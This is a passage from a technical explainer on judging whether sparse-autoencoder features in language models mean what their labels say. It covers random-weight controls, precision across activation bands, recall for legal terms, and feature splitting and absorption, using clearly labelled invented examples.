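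Bricken and colleagues ran a control of this kind on their one-layer language model. They shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, which kept the values but destroyed any structure learned in training. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activity. Many of the features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired on parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, but the team could not find a sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training gives a model's activity more structure than it would get from the text alone.

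Heap and colleagues extended this test to larger models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original Pythia models and on versions with random weights. One version was the model before any training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but one of these kept the trained token embeddings. They also included a control that gave a token a new random vector every time it occurred.

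For each SAE, a language model wrote labels for 100 features and was then scored on a task called fuzzing. Given passages with certain tokens marked, it had to judge from the label alone whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance.

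Some features from untrained models even seem to track legal vocabulary. In Pythia-6.9B before training, one feature fires on the word "rules". Its label begins "References to established guidelines, regulations, or standards", and it scored 0.842. Another fires on "papers", and its label mentions court documents, although its three strongest examples are about abrasive papers, essays and a driver's documents. The labels describe what these words often mean to people, which the untrained network had not learned.

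The trained and random models did differ in how many different tokens made a feature fire. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero if all of a feature's activation in its top examples is on one token and increases as the activation spreads over more tokens. The table gives examples from Pythia-6.9B.

| Weights | Layer | What the feature fires on | Entropy | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
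| Untrained | 0 | "rules" | 0.061 | 0.842 |
| Random | 24 | "vegetables" | 0.000 | 0.960 |
| Random, with trained token vectors | 28 | "&" | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Trained | 0 | "Kre" | 0.009 | 0.961 |
| Trained | 16 | Words about death and mourning, among others | 0.544 | 0.867 |
| Trained | 20 | Parts of personal names | 0.639 | 0.900 |

In the trained models, entropy increased in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and a high score. The random models' features stayed simple in all layers, and those with higher entropy usually had worse scores. A feature can also have a high score despite a bad label. The label for the "Kre" feature describes words beginning with "Re", which fits none of the five examples.

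### Why a feature for "court" is weak evidence

Random weights can give rise to single-word features because they don't erase the identity of a word. An untrained model still assigns "court" the same starting vector each time. Suppose that we can write a token's vector as

x = Dz

where z is a long list of numbers, mostly zeros, that records which token is present, and each column of D is the direction for one entry. If a layer multiplies this by a random matrix W, the result is

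Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so an SAE that picks out a few active parts at a time can still find "court". Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that this sparse structure could survive a random network with a ReLU step, and might even become more pronounced. They leave open which effect explains the results in full language models. Their control removed the consistent starting vectors, so its failure fits the explanation.

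A feature that fires on every "court" and nothing else shows only that the layer still contains information from the input. The model may have learned a great deal about courts, but this feature is not evidence of that.

Even in a trained model, a feature that fires on every "court" could be a blend of separate features for appeals, sports and royalty that a small SAE has merged. Bricken and colleagues found features that fired on every instance of one token. This puzzled them, because the model could get the same effect more simply by learning which tokens tend to follow each other. With a larger SAE, a feature for the token "P" at the start of a word split into many, each for "P" in a different context.

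A feature would be better evidence of learning if it fired on "court" only in its legal sense, or on "court", "tribunal" and "judge" alike, because random weights have no tendency to treat those three words similarly. But the similarity might come from the trained starting vectors, where related words can already be close together, rather than from anything the later layers compute.

The courtroom feature's Neuronpedia list from the previous section repeats a single word, so an untrained network could easily match it. The "legal terms and rulings" list would be much harder to get from random weights because it includes several verbs for court decisions.

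### How much do the random-network results prove?

Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs find something real in trained models, though they don't claim that SAEs find nothing real. In the smallest Pythia models, random versions had relatively low scores, which is consistent with the clear difference that Bricken and colleagues saw in their one-layer model. The gap between trained and random versions narrowed as model size increased.

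The kind of data may matter too. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues on models trained on board games, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs because a single rare word often corresponds to a concept. In chess, a useful concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, need not be rare or correspond to any one symbol. If so, random networks give misleadingly good results for features like vocabulary.

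In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. GPT-4o-mini labeled each feature from up to 15 of its top sequences, then used the label to predict which of 100 other sequences would activate the feature. The predictions were right 87% of the time for SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values, compared with 90% for ordinary SAEs.

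This is less damaging than it sounds. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which leaves a vector of length 1 with a perpendicular component of length up to 0.6 that training can change. Training also shaped the encoder, which determines when a feature fires. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's directions at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. They present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

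Their other experiment is more worrying for anyone interpreting a single feature. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and tested four kinds of SAE on it. All four reconstructed the activity fairly well, accounting for 71% of its variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The features the SAEs recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones. A feature for an uncommon legal concept could easily be missing from an SAE, and a legal-looking feature that does appear may not match any single thing in the model.

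A researcher can partly check for this by retraining the SAE with a different random seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features from a randomly initialized GPT-2 can get high scores for their labels but do not reappear with another seed. Bricken and colleagues had earlier compared SAEs from two language models trained with different seeds. The median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. A legal-looking feature that reappears each time is less likely to be an accident of SAE training, but its label could still be misleading.

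### What a top list can still establish

A top list contains measured activations, such as 38.59 on "courtroom" in a certain passage. One measurement can disprove a claim that allows no exceptions. A strong activation on "arthouse" would disprove "fires only on legal terms", and a zero on "plaintiff" would disprove "fires on every legal term". But no number of matching examples could prove either claim.

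A list of top examples can also show that a feature's strongest activations occur disproportionately in legal text, if the corpus is varied enough. Suppose that 1% of a corpus is legal, and that all 20 top passages are legal but come from just four documents. If strong activations had no connection with law, the probability that four independent documents would all be legal would be 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. In a corpus that is 90% legal, the probability would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the list would be little evidence of a connection. Even in the first corpus, the pattern might come from something that legal documents have in common, such as their formality.

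The "legal terms and rulings" list therefore supports "verbs that report what a court decided" only as a description of that feature's strongest activations. The list also suggests testing whether the feature responds equally well to a decision by a referee or a school board. If it does, the first signs may be among its weaker activations, which the list leaves out.

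## Does the feature still mark legal text when it fires weakly?

To find out whether a feature still marks legal text when it fires weakly, a researcher has to read passages with activations ranging from just above zero to the maximum, and calculate precision separately for strong and weak firings.

### Sampling in bands

A simple random sample of firings gives a fair estimate of overall precision but includes very few strong firings, because weak ones usually far outnumber them. If 1% of a feature's firings are strong, a random sample of 100 will include about one. The usual solution is to divide the activation range into bands and read the same number of passages from each. Bricken and colleagues used 11 evenly spaced levels between zero and each feature's maximum. The precision for a band is the share of its passages that fit the proposed meaning.

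Evenly spaced bands hold very different numbers of firings, so overall precision is a weighted average:

precision = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here w is a band's share of all firings and p is its precision. The numbers below are invented.

| Band | Activation | Share of firings | Mean activation | Legal share of the band | Legal firings, as a share of all firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Above 8 | 1% | 10 | 100% | 1.0% |
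| Medium | 2 to 8 | 9% | 4 | 90% | 8.1% |
| Weak | Below 2 | 90% | 0.5 | 40% | 36.0% |

The last column adds up to 45%, the feature's overall precision. Averaging the three precisions without weighting them would wrongly give 77%.

Counting firings treats an activation of 0.1 the same as one of 10, but the decoder adds the feature's direction in proportion to the activation. Multiplying each band's share of firings by its mean activation gives 0.10, 0.36 and 0.45, a total of 0.91. Legal text contributes 0.10, 0.324 and 0.18 to these bands, a total of 0.604, or 66% of the feature's total activation. Bricken and colleagues plotted their Arabic-script feature with the same weighting, and most of its total activation came from Arabic script.

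Both figures are correct. The 45% is the chance that a passage is legal when we know only that the feature is on. The 66% is the share of the feature's total contribution to the rebuilt vectors that comes from legal passages.

With 50 passages from each band, all from different documents, the overall estimate of 45% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, nearly all of it from the weak band. Reading 20 strong, 30 medium and 100 weak passages instead takes the same effort and reduces the margin to about 9 points.

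Instead of dividing activations into bands, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compare whole distributions of activations and score how well the activations separate one concept from another. This avoids choosing cut-offs, but a single score can't show at what activation strength a feature stops being reliable.

### A feature that a program can check

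Bricken and colleagues measured an average precision of 81% for their Arabic-script feature, but precision varied widely with activation strength. When the feature was barely active, only 25% of its firings were on Arabic script, compared with 98% above an activation of 5.

Reading the feature as "Arabic script" is therefore wrong for three out of four of its weakest firings. But 25% is about 190 times Arabic's 0.13% share of the text, so even a very weak firing is strong evidence of Arabic text. We need to compare the 40% in the invented example with the legal share of the corpus in the same way.

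To get these figures without reading every token, the team gave each token a score:

score(s) = log [P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)]

The top of the fraction is how often the token s occurs in Arabic-script text, and the bottom is how often it occurs in the whole dataset. A score of zero means the token is equally common in both. By Bayes' rule, the fraction also equals P(Arabic script | s) / P(Arabic script), so for a token that never occurs outside Arabic-script text it is 1/0.0013, or about 770, which gives a score of 6.6 with natural logarithms. Most tokens score either close to that maximum or far below it, because a character either belongs to the script or doesn't.

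The same team's feature for DNA sequences shows how such a score can make a feature look much less precise at low activations than it is. They modeled DNA as random strings of the letters A, T, C and G, and scored at least two tokens at a time because a single token such as "CAT" is also an English word. All ten random examples above an activation of 6 were DNA. At weaker activations, the feature often fired on text that the score did not classify as DNA. The team checked examples of these disagreements and found that the feature had fired correctly in all but two. The score had missed sequences with a space in them, such as "TGG AGT", and the opening characters that come before a sequence.

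### Building a score for legal text

Applying the same method to law requires a legal corpus, such as court opinions, statutes and contracts, and a general corpus like the one used to find the feature's firings. A program counts how often each token occurs in each corpus and takes the logarithm of the ratio. Tokens missing from one corpus need a small added count, since otherwise the ratio would be zero or infinite.

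The counts below are invented. The last column is calculated on the assumption that 1% of the general corpus is legal text. A researcher could estimate the actual share by classifying a random sample of documents from the corpus.

| Token | Per million, legal corpus | Per million, general corpus | Ratio | Score | Chance that the token is in legal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plaintiff" | 1,200 | 15 | 80 | 4.4 | 80% |
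| "court" | 3,000 | 150 | 20 | 3.0 | 20% |
| "party" | 1,000 | 250 | 4 | 1.4 | 4% |
| "the" | 60,000 | 50,000 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2% |
| "banana" | 0.2 | 4 | 0.05 | −3.0 | 0.05% |

These tokens can't be sorted into legal and non-legal the way characters can be sorted into Arabic and non-Arabic. Bricken and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with base64. The token "fr" can be part of a base64 string, but it is also a common abbreviation for French. Their base64 score was too broad as well, because it was high for hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. The score's correlation with the base64 feature was only 0.38, compared with 0.74 for Arabic script.

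The cut-off therefore matters much more for law than for Arabic script, where the team could count every token with a score above zero as Arabic. For law, that rule would count "the" as legal, and also "party", even though 96% of the uses of "party" are outside legal text. A cut-off at a ratio of 50, which corresponds to a 50% chance of being in legal text, would keep "plaintiff" and exclude "court".

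Scoring the surrounding words should also help, because "party" next to "indemnify" is more likely to be legal than "party" next to "balloons". The simplest way is to add the scores of all the tokens in a window, which amounts to multiplying their ratios. But this assumes that the tokens occur independently, and legal words occur together. Three tokens with a ratio of 4 have a combined ratio of 64, or a 64% chance of legal text. Four have a combined ratio of 256, which would mean an impossible 256% chance. The sum can still rank passages by how legal they are, but someone has to read a sample to choose the cut-off.

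Scoring single tokens tests whether the feature fires on legal terms (reading 2), while scoring windows of tokens tests whether it fires in legal passages (reading 4).

No score will be perfect, and its errors can distort the comparison between bands. If a share p of a band is legal, and the program recognizes a share h of legal passages but also accepts a share e of the others, the measured precision is

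m = ph + (1 − p)e

If h is 80% and e is 5%, the strong band in the invented example would measure 80% instead of 100%, and the weak band 35% instead of 40%. The weak band would measure only 23% if the program recognized just half of its legal passages, perhaps because weak firings tend to be on less typical legal writing. The share of legal text would then seem to fall faster than it does as the feature fires more weakly. As with DNA, this can be checked by reading some of the passages on which the feature and the program disagree.

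### Asking a reader to judge

Bricken and colleagues used a human rater for features that no simple program can check. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were features. The 14-point rubric covered his confidence in an explanation, how well it fit the activations and the output weights, and how specific it was. The median feature interval scored 12, which meant a confident, specific explanation that fit both the activations and the output weights. The median neuron scored 0, which meant he could not form any hypothesis about it.

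Stronger activation intervals also fit the explanations better than weaker ones. The Arabic-script feature showed the same pattern, but this result covers a wider range of features, which the team had not picked for being easy to check.

The gap between 12 and 0 is too large to be a matter of taste, but the study has other limits. One of the paper's authors did all the rating, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed. Each feature or neuron had about 2.5 intervals on average, and intervals from the same feature are not independent. The model was also very small. The median gives every interval equal weight, so if most firings are in the weakest interval, as in the invented example, the typical firing is less interpretable than the typical interval.

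Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, replaced the human rater with a language model. They studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger Anthropic model, many of whose features were too abstract for a score based on token frequencies. They took about 1,000 activations of each of four features (the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure) and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text at each activation matched the feature's description. Opus rated the text at strong activations as highly consistent with the descriptions, and its ratings fell as the activations got weaker.

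The team checked some of the ratings by hand and chose these four features because their meanings were straightforward. A legal-looking feature would be a harder case, because a rater who interprets "legal terms" broadly could make a poor label look precise in every band. Including passages where the feature is off would show what share of ordinary text the rater accepts as legal.

### Are weak firings noise?

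If a feature fires strongly only on legal text but weakly on both legal and other text, we could ignore the weak activations as noise. Templeton and colleagues expect the very weakest activations not to mean much, and report that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make a feature more specific without making the reconstruction much worse.

Noise can arise because feature directions outnumber the dimensions of the activity space, so they can't all be at right angles. Suppose an insurance feature adds its direction to the activity vector with a strength of 8, and the dot product of that direction with the legal feature's encoder row is 0.1. The insurance feature then adds 0.8 to the legal feature's sum. If the offset b_e subtracts 0.5, the legal feature fires at 0.3 on a passage unrelated to law.

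The second language model that Bricken and colleagues trained provides some evidence for this view. The activations of its Arabic-script feature had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first model's feature, but it was more specific to Arabic script at activations between 0 and 1. At least some of the first feature's errors at weak activations were therefore peculiar to the first model or its SAE.

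Strong firings also affect the model's output more. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output is almost proportional to its activation, so an activation of 10 has about 20 times the effect of one of 0.5. Bricken and colleagues think something similar holds in larger models, but they say the argument for that case is not conclusive.

Many weak firings occur on text related to the feature's strongest examples. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. The transit feature, which fires strongly on trains and tunnels, fires weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a feature may fire most strongly on central examples and weakly on related ideas, or that its strength may represent the model's confidence that the concept is present. They add that the description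 of the feature may be slightly wrong, which would be clearest at low activations.

For a legal-looking feature, the important possibility is that the label is too narrow. Suppose the weak firings of the "legal terms and rulings" feature include umpires, school boards and insurance companies announcing decisions. These firings would lower its precision as a feature for court rulings, but they would be correct for a feature that tracks formal decisions. Dismissing them as noise would leave the wrong label in place.

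Even if each weak firing has little influence, there may be many of them. In the invented example, the weak band contributes 0.45 of the 0.91 total activation, or 49%. Setting everything below 2 to zero would raise precision from 45% to 91% but remove 80% of the legal firings. That would suit someone who wants to flag a few passages that are certainly legal, but not someone who wants to know what the feature does in the model.

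The two views make different predictions about the weak firings that aren't legal, so a researcher can test them on a single feature:

- If they are noise from overlapping directions, they should be a miscellany, and each should coincide with a strong firing of some other feature whose direction overlaps. Many should disappear in an SAE trained with another seed.
- If they are related ideas, a reader should be able to describe them in a phrase, such as "decisions by officials who are not judges", and that phrase should also fit new weak firings.
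- If strength represents confidence, the activation should rise as evidence accumulates. "Sentence" should get a weaker response after "she read the" than after "the judge read the", and a stronger one again after "the judge convicted him and read the".

The answer may depend on how weakly the feature fires. Firings at a third of the maximum could be on related ideas, while those at a hundredth could be mostly noise, so it helps to divide the weak band further before deciding. With 11 equal intervals, the lowest would contain everything from the faintest firing to several percent of the maximum. Halving the cut-off for each successive band (8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on) would show more.

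### Weak activations in neurons

The comparison between features and neurons also depends on how weak activations are counted. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He writes that the 90% figure changes with the threshold for counting weak activations. When he considered only strong activations in the smaller samples he had studied more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

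His examples of weak activations resemble those from the Golden Gate Bridge feature. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Someone who counts these as separate meanings, rather than extensions of one meaning, will find many more polysemantic neurons.

Comparing his 90% with the median neuron's 0 out of 14 doesn't show that neurons are now easy to read, because the two studies used very different models and Jermyn's ratings covered the whole activation range. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, likewise notes that the much-quoted rise from 1.7% of neurons in 2023 to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. For a closer comparison, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7%, and with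 newer AI tools judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The model is the same, but the tools and the standard for a single meaning changed.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire tested how much weak activations matter to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. When they kept the most active 7.8% of neurons in the chosen groups on each token and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. The stronger an activation was, the more the model depended on it and the more precisely they could describe it, although some neurons were polysemantic.

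The result varies a lot between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token, and the largest had to keep 21.5%. Even the model that Tigges and colleagues used needed 12% once the count included the group of always-on neurons that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

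"Weak" means something different for a neuron than for an SAE feature, so none of this shows that a feature's weak firings are unimportant. Most neurons in these models have some activity on every token, and Tigges and colleagues found that the influential activations were mainly in the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's values. The GPT-2 Small feature labeled "legal terms and court-related actions" is at zero on more than 99.5% of tokens, so even its weakest firing is in the top 0.5% of its values. The SAE has already removed most of what Tigges and colleagues removed from the neurons, and the dispute over weak firings is about the nonzero activations that remain.

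Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, which further weakens the case for preferring SAE features by default. But Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe neurons as polysemantic because each one contributes to several features of the computation, depending on context.

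This disagreement is partly about what counts as a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that a unit has one meaning if it corresponds to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation and splitting it further would not improve the explanation. By that standard, high precision in every activation band is evidence of a single meaning but not proof.

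The contexts in which a neuron fires can, alone, be a poor guide to what it does. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the token "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone sorting its activations into bands would find computer security and the Bible, and would probably call it polysemantic. The word "John" doesn't appear in an automated description of when the neuron fires.

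In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Researchers could make the same comparison for a legal-looking feature in each activation band. If a search for a list of legal terms finds legal passages as precisely as the feature's weak firings do, those firings add little to the feature's value as a detector.

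## Which legal terms does the feature miss?

A list of top examples can't show a feature's recall, because it includes only passages where the feature fired. Reading weaker activations doesn't help, since the feature fired on those too. A feature that fires on "statute" and "tort" but never on "plaintiff" can have a list that looks just as convincing as the list for a feature that fires on all three.

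The top passages contain some legal terms that don't activate the feature, but these aren't a fair sample of the terms it misses, because every top passage has at least one token that does activate it. A lease in which no token activates the feature won't appear, even if it is full of legal terms.

### Counting hits and misses

To find the legal terms the feature misses, a researcher needs text that was chosen without using the feature's activations. The researcher collects documents of several types, marks every legal term in them, runs the documents through the model and records whether the feature fires on each marked term.

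Terms that span several tokens need a rule for what counts as a hit. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, used only the first token of each word. That would understate the recall of a feature that fires at the end of a word. The Arabic-script feature behaves similarly, typically firing only on the last token of a character. Counting a hit when the feature fires on any token of the term avoids this problem.

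The counts below are invented. Each cell shows how often the feature fired out of the number of times the term occurred.

| Term | Court opinions | Contracts | News | All documents | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "court" | 190 of 200 | 16 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 270 of 300 | 90% |
| "statute" | 54 of 60 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 68 of 80 | 85% |
| "plaintiff" | 2 of 100 | – | 0 of 20 | 2 of 120 | 2% |
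| "indemnify" | 1 of 5 | 12 of 60 | – | 13 of 65 | 20% |
| "lessee" | 1 of 5 | 6 of 30 | – | 7 of 35 | 20% |
| All five | 248 of 370 | 42 of 120 | 70 of 110 | 360 of 600 | 60% |

The feature fires on 60% of the occurrences of legal terms in this text, but half of all the occurrences are the word "court". Recall drops from 60% to 43% when each term has equal weight, and the lower figure is a better guide to how much of the legal vocabulary the feature covers.

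The feature's recall is 67% in court opinions and 35% in contracts, mainly because contracts contain more of the terms it misses. Recall for "indemnify" and "lessee" is 20% in both types of document. A reader who saw only the totals could easily mistake this difference in vocabulary for an effect of document type.

The feature misses contract terms, which suggests a narrower label, such as "litigation terms". But its failure to activate on "plaintiff" needs a different explanation, because no sensible label would include "court" and "statute" and leave out "plaintiff".

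### Choosing the list of terms

A legal dictionary is the most obvious source of terms, but it will include "party", "notice" and "consideration", which mostly occur in their everyday senses. Corpus linguists instead compare word frequencies in legal and general text, which is how legal tokens were scored earlier. This needs no legal judgement, but a strict cut-off removes "court". Lawyers can also mark each legal use in the text itself. They can tell a party to a contract from a birthday party, but marking is slow, and a second lawyer has to mark some of the same text to measure how much the two agree.

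The choice can change the result a lot. In the invented example, suppose "party", "notice" and "consideration" occur another 900 times, 300 of them in a legal sense, and the feature fires on 45 of those 300 and on none of the other 600.

| Source of the list | What it counts | Occurrences | Hits | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five terms above | Every use | 600 | 360 | 60% |
| Legal dictionary | Every use of all eight words | 1,500 | 405 | 27% |
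| Lawyers' marking | Legal uses of all eight words | 900 | 405 | 45% |
| Corpus comparison with a strict cut-off | "Plaintiff", "indemnify" and "lessee" | 220 | 22 | 10% |

The feature and the text are the same in every row. A recall figure therefore means little without the list behind it.

### Finding cases without a list

A language model can also find the relevant text. Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson tried this in a 2024 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research. They used the four Claude 3 Sonnet features whose activations Claude 3 Opus had already rated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10 for relevance to each feature's concept. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to give enough data. For each of the other three concepts, the team counted a snippet rated 9 or 10 as a hit if that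 concept's feature fired anywhere in it.

Even by this generous standard, the features didn't fire on most of the relevant snippets. The brain sciences feature, for example, missed a passage about why axons fail to grow through scar tissue. All three features were still among the most responsive 10% or so in the SAE, so the team hadn't just picked bad ones. Some features with higher recall were less specific. The one that fired on the most neuroscience snippets seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, whether or not they involved the brain.

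The result depends on how broad the description is. A feature could miss most text that fits "discussions of neuroscience" while responding reliably to something narrower. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoided using descriptions in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated the feature, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for new passages of the same kind. They measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of ten new passages that activated it.

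They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they tested did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched passages did not cause these failures. In a blind comparison, human raters judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it.

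Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million features, compared with between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with about 65,000. Tian and colleagues excluded features from these averages if they fired too rarely or often stopped firing on shortened passages. That removed 51% of the features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest. A legal feature that depends on the opening of a contract would probably be excluded.

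A feature can have high sensitivity on this test and still have low recall for its published label. The "legal terms and rulings" feature could fire on every new sentence in which a court "ruled" or "upheld" something and still stay inactive on nearly all legal terms. Low sensitivity would be more worrying, because it would mean the feature misses cases just like its own top examples.

### Splitting one legal feature into several

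One reason for low recall is feature splitting. A small SAE has to cover a broad subject with one feature, while a larger SAE can reconstruct the model's activations more accurately with several narrower ones. When Bricken and colleagues increased their SAE from 512 features to 4,096, a single feature for base64 text became three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that encode readable text. Each has lower recall for "base64" than the original feature, although none is faulty. Features can also merge and recombine as the SAE grows, so splitting doesn't always follow a tree.

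Two Neuronpedia features from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small look like an example of this. One, from an SAE with 768 features, is labeled "legal terms and information related to court cases and laws" and has a density of 4.270%. The other, from an SAE with 24,576 features, is labeled "legal terms and court-related actions" and has a density of 0.454%. In samples of the same size from the same collection, the first fired about 134,000 times and the second about 14,300 times.

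The labels are nearly identical, but they can't both be accurate. A common way to combine precision and recall is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × hits / (firings + tokens that fit)

If 2% of the tokens were legal terms, the rarer feature could fire on at most 23% of them, even if it never fired on anything else. The more common feature could fire on all of them, but its precision could then be at most 47%. Changing the share of legal terms would raise one of these limits and lower the other. Even at the best compromise, a share of about 1.4%, neither feature could have an F1 above 0.49, so at least one of them is a poor detector of legal terms whatever the true share is.

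Neither page links the two features, and similar labels don't prove that one is a split of the other. Bricken and colleagues test for this by computing the cosine similarity between two features' activations, first on the tokens where one fires and then on the tokens where the other fires. They treat the features as connected if the larger result is above about 0.4. Even if the GPT-2 features passed this test, and the rarer one fired only on tokens where the more common one also fires, it would account for only 11% of the more common one's firings. A researcher would still have to find out which features, if any, cover the other 89%.

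### When a specific feature takes over

A narrower label can usually describe the gaps left by splitting. Absorption leaves gaps that seem arbitrary, because a general feature fails to fire on a case that clearly fits. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that the sparsity penalty can cause this whenever one concept always implies another.

This invented example shows how the feature could miss "plaintiff". Suppose the model represents every legal term with a direction L and adds a second direction P for the word "plaintiff", where L and P have length 1 and are at right angles. The vector for "statute" is L, and the vector for "plaintiff" is L + P.

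1. The SAE starts with one feature for L and one for P. Both fire with a strength of 1 on "plaintiff", so the reconstruction is perfect and the activations add up to 2.
2. Training can change the direction of the "plaintiff" feature from P to L + P. This feature can now rebuild the vector alone, with an activation of 1.
3. The legal feature must now stay off on "plaintiff", or the decoder would add L twice. An encoder row of L − P achieves this. On "statute" it gives (L − P)·L = 1, and on "plaintiff" it gives (L − P)·(L + P) = 1 − 1 = 0.

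The reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is smaller, so training favours this arrangement. If the SAE keeps every direction at length 1, the "plaintiff" feature has to fire at √2, about 1.4, which is still less than 2. The total reduction in the penalty grows with the number of times the word occurs, so the legal feature may be more likely to miss a common legal word than a rare one.

The top examples would not show this. The legal feature's list would contain "statute", "tort" and "court", and the other feature would look like an ordinary one-word feature, even though its direction includes the general legal direction.

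Absorption can also be partial. In one simulation by Chanin and colleagues, the strength of the general direction varied slightly, and the general feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 when the specific direction was also present. In another, the specific direction appeared without the general one 5% of the time, and the general feature fired at 0.67. So a word like "plaintiff" may be closely connected with law even if the feature fires weakly on it. The second simulation suggests that words with everyday senses, such as "court", should be less prone to full absorption than words with only a legal sense.

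To look for absorption in real models, the team chose a property that a program could check, the first letter of a word. One feature for Gemma 2 2B seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A second feature, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction was about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the first feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off made the model much less confident that "short" begins with S. After the team removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

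They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in SAEs that were larger or had fewer features active at once. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases in which the general feature is completely off and one other feature clearly dominates.

First letters are an unusually strict case, since "short" always starts with S. How common absorption is among legal terms is an open question, but a researcher can look for it in a particular feature. The researcher first trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate legal terms from other words using the model's original activity vectors. Absorption is a likely explanation if the probe classifies "plaintiff" as legal, the legal feature is off, and the feature that fires instead has a component along the probe's direction.

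New training methods may reduce the problem. *C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to penalties that treat each example separately, and adds a term that rewards consistent use of features across examples. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports less absorption in two language models after disrupting patterns of words that occur together in the training text.

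### Testing several features together

Low recall disproves the claim that a feature fires on legal terms in general. The SAE may still cover legal vocabulary with several features, which we can test by counting a term as a hit if any feature in a group fires on it.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for choosing such a group of features in vision models. The procedure picks the feature that best matches the cases people have marked, sets aside the cases that feature covers, and repeats this on the rest until adding another feature would no longer raise the group's F1. The table shows the results of applying it to the 600 invented occurrences of five legal terms.

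| Group | Legal terms covered | Firings on other words | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original feature | 360 | 40 | 60% | 90% | 0.72 |
| With a "plaintiff" feature | 478 | 45 | 80% | 91% | 0.85 |
| With a contract-terms feature as well | 550 | 80 | 92% | 87% | 0.89 |

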